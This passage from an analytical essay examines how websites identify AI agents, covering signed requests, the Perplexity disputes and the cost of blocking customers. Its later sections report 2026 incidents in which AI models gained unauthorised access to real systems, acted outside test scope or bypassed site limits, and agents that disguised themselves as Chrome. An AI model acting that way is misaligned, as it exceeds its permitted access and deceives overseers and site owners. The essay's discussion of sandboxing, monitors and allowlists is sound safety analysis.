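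Any program can also give a false name. Rijo warns that a visitor calling itself ChatGPT or ClaudeBot may be something else. Kang and colleagues cite a study by Li and colleagues that found large numbers of bots posing as people's browsers. The bots' TLS handshakes showed that they were much simpler programs, as the second prediction would lead us to expect of imitators.

Few sites go beyond asking. In an academic count that Kang and colleagues cite, only 2% of the 10,000 most popular sites actively blocked bots. In June 2026, DataDome sent ten test bots to the homepages of 21,491 popular sites. All ten got through on 65.3% of the sites, and only 2.4% of the sites stopped every bot. The test may understate how well sites are protected, because a shop can leave its homepage open and still guard its login and payment pages.

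The third prediction was that deployed detection would rely mostly on exemptions and on tests that are easy to run. Checking a crawler's declared name is about the easiest test to run, and crawlers send nearly all the AI traffic that DataDome recognises. This supports the prediction for crawlers. There is less evidence for agents in ordinary browsers, because no operator has published how many visits it judged by address, by name or by behaviour. Most of the tested sites seem to have applied no effective test, which the prediction did not cover.

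### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth lets an agent prove its identity with a cryptographic signature instead of just stating a name. It works in four steps:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own website.
2. When the agent requests a page, its software uses the private key to sign parts of the request, including the name of the site it is visiting and an expiry time.
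3. The site, or a company that filters visitors for it, fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the site applies whatever rule it has set for that operator.

Someone who copies a signed request can't use it at another site or after it expires. Shadowsocks developers used timestamps in a similar way to protect their servers against the Great Firewall's replays.

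OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025, and Cloudflare and Amazon Web Services can check such signatures for the sites they protect. A valid signature proves that the request came from whoever holds the key, but not that the agent will behave well. A missing signature is almost no help in telling agents from people, because people's browsers don't sign their requests either.

Signing can even make the remaining agents harder to detect, because the agents that identify themselves are no longer among the unsigned visits. Suppose a site has 10,000 visits, 100 of them by agents, and runs a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate on every unsigned visit.

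| Agents that sign | Unsigned agents flagged | People flagged | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 50 of 100 | 45 | 99 | 31% |
| 90 of 100 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The site can reliably identify the agents that sign, but its alarms about all other visitors become less reliable. It can't solve this by blocking every unsigned visitor, because that would shut out all human customers.

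Developers also need a reason to sign their agents. Cloudflare's free filter stopped only one agent in the FP-Agent test, Manus, probably because it stated its name. If sites use declared identity mainly to decide which agents to block, developers will do better by keeping theirs anonymous. Signing becomes worthwhile once sites give signed agents something in return, such as access to a checkout page.

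### The disputes over Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of crawling sites that had prohibited it. Cloudflare had set up new websites, barred all bots from them and asked Perplexity's service about their contents, and the service gave detailed answers. According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, more requests came from software that presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser.

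Perplexity replied that its assistant fetches a page because a person has asked about it, so it acts as that person's agent and should not count as a crawler. The company also said Cloudflare had mistaken another firm's browser traffic for Perplexity's.

The new websites are good evidence that Perplexity's service could fetch forbidden pages, since hardly anyone else knew the sites existed. They are weaker evidence of how often this happened elsewhere, because Cloudflare had to decide which anonymous requests were Perplexity's. Perplexity's argument that it acts for users doesn't rebut the charge of disguise, because an assistant can work for a person and still give its own name. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in the dispute, because it sells bot filters.

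Amazon sued Perplexity that November over Comet, a browser whose agent can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon complained that the agent disguised itself as Chrome. Perplexity answered that an agent should have the same rights as the user it works for, and accused Amazon of protecting its advertising business. In March 2026 a federal judge in California provisionally barred the agent from customers' accounts, reasoning that the customers had given permission but Amazon had not. An appeals court soon put the order on hold.

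These disputes bear on the fourth prediction, that evidence accumulated over a lasting identity will work better than single verdicts, and that evaders will turn to short-lived identities. If Cloudflare's account is correct, one company switched to anonymous requests when sites blocked its declared name, which fits the prediction about evaders, but this is a single contested case. The prediction about accumulated evidence remains untested because nobody has published a comparison between judging an agent on its whole history and judging it on single visits.

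A signing key would give a site the lasting identity it needs for such a history, but only for operators willing to sign. A customer's account also lasts, but it belongs to the customer. If Amazon suspends an account after collecting evidence that an agent is using it, the customer loses the account, at very little loss to the agent's developer.

### Turning away real customers

Meta's Muse shows how a reasonable rule against bots can also block people. Muse is a personal agent that runs a browser on a cloud virtual machine, so its requests reach websites from a data centre rather than the user's home. In DataDome's sample, 99.3% of Muse's requests came from cloud companies or content delivery networks. But the traffic rose and fell over the day like human activity, rather than following a crawler's schedule.

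Pogorelec reports that Muse sent 29.1 million requests in its first 12 days of full availability. In the sample, 8.9% went to login, payment, sign-up, shopping-cart or form pages. If the sample is representative, that is about 2.6 million requests, including 2.1 million to forms. Some may have been spam, but many probably came from people who wanted to book, buy or ask something, and a site that refuses all data-centre traffic turns those people away.

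Websites could treat visitors from data centres with suspicion, as the Great Firewall did with rented servers, because hardly any customers came from there. As more people shop through cloud-based agents, this approach risks turning away more customers. DataDome's head of threat research recommends that sites verify each agent's identity and decide what it may do. The advice is sensible, but it also describes a service that DataDome might sell.

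The fifth prediction, about collateral damage, implies that sites that depend on human customers should admit doubtful visitors more readily. The finding that 65.3% of sites let every test bot in does not confirm this, because many owners may not have bought a filter. Fear of losing customers is also a poor explanation for letting in crawlers, because Known Agents finds that only 0.1% of human visits come from links in AI chats. DataDome tested sites in 15 industries, so a fairer test is possible if someone first estimates what each industry would lose by turning away a customer.

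Few companies depend on shoppers more than Amazon, yet it went to court to keep a shopping agent out. This fits the prediction only if collateral damage means the sales Amazon would actually lose, and neither company has published that figure. The loss may be small, because a customer who can't use Comet can still buy the same item on Amazon's site. If Perplexity is right about the advertising, Amazon may lose more by admitting the agent than by excluding it.

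### Networks that refuse by default

AI companies also have to control agents on their own networks, where they can use measures that a shop can't. They expanded these controls in response to several incidents in 2026.

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner. Five days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had acted outside the permitted scope in nine of 43 test runs. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its normal practice at the time. It has since changed that practice, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting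 incident* (2026).

In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model briefly gained limited internet access. The company resumed training on 1 October and now trains these models without the live internet. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) quotes OpenAI's new principle of drawing a strict boundary around what an agent may use and enforcing it "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it". The boundary is one of several layers of protection in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the system automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds.

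Anthropic described a further set of unintended actions in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. Some involved real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). It intends to keep access off until it is confident that it can control its agents.

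In July 2025, Dataconomy had already relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had adopted a "deny-by-default" internet policy, along with fingerprint scanners and offline computers, to protect its technology. The incidents of 2026 gave AI companies reason to also use such rules to protect outsiders from the companies' own models.

### Why an allowlist is affordable there

The theory section's model, which weighs the harm from misses against the harm from wrongful blocks, explains much of why a laboratory and a shop treat unlisted connections differently. Suppose that one unlisted connection in 10,000 is harmful. Refusing them all then makes sense only if letting a harmful one through does at least 9,999 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one.

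This is plausible in a laboratory, where a wrongful block may waste a few minutes of computing or an engineer's time to add an entry to the list, while a miss may let a model break into someone else's system. For a shop, a miss may let a bot copy a page of prices, while a wrongful block may lose a sale, so the shop can't justify refusing unknown visitors even if many more of them are bots.

A laboratory's list of permitted connections can also be very short. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks its partners to run cybersecurity tests in a sealed environment that allows only one outside connection, to the interface used to run the model. Anthropic's computing clusters also block all outgoing traffic by default. A shop, however, can't list its customers in advance, just as Iran and Russia couldn't list everything a whole country needs.

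Detection alone would be a weak substitute because harmful events are rare. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing records of more than 141,000 cybersecurity tests. If each incident had been a single test, a monitor that caught all three but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others would have raised 141 false alarms, and only about 2% of its alarms would have been correct. That is tolerable in testing. Anthropic now uses a classifier that blocks a suspicious action, ends the test and alerts a person, so a false alarm ends only one test. The same precision would be harder to accept on a website, which would turn away 141 customers to stop three agents.

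The decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic fit the fifth prediction better than anything measured on the open web. Browsing was as useful to their models in October as in June, but the harm the companies expected from a miss had changed. Besides the incidents, the companies faced pressure from the government. IANS reports that Anthropic's disclosures prompted the White House to direct AI firms to secure their systems.

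An allowlist works only as well as it is enforced. The July incidents happened in an environment that was supposed to be offline, and when OpenAI later attacked its own research systems, it found previously unknown software flaws as well as configuration mistakes. Permitted entries also carry some risk. In November 2025 Microsoft reported malware that used an AI provider's interface as cover, much as circumvention tools once used domain fronting.

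### What default refusal costs

OpenAI acknowledges that live internet access is useful for teaching models to browse. A model trained offline has to practise on copies or simulations, which don't include every odd page and broken form it will meet in use. Restricting live access therefore limits practice in the skill that web agents need. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic says its alignment training is not yet good enough for searching and computer use, so the company has to improve its models' conduct on the web while giving them less of the web to practise on.

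Sealing a network can also cause problems if it makes a task impossible. Anthropic observes that when a test's target is offline or a task has no solution, agents often look for other ways to finish it, which makes them more likely to exceed the test's limits. It therefore asks its partners to confirm that each task is solvable before they start, and to state the limits as instructions. A tester should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than that it has no access, because the second statement may be false.

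The work takes staff away from other projects. In a wider security effort that began in April, before the incidents, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and paused most new features. Default blocking was only one part of that effort, so it accounts for only some of the diverted staff and paused features. After the incidents, the company also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for manual review at the end of August.

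Customers who want a similar restriction can choose a compromise in which ChatGPT searches only pages that OpenAI has already stored. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes this setting, which is meant for schools, hospitals and other organisations. Users still get answers from the web, but coverage varies by site, language and region, and some pages are older than others. A page's age hardly matters for a historical question, but someone checking today's train times may get an outdated timetable.
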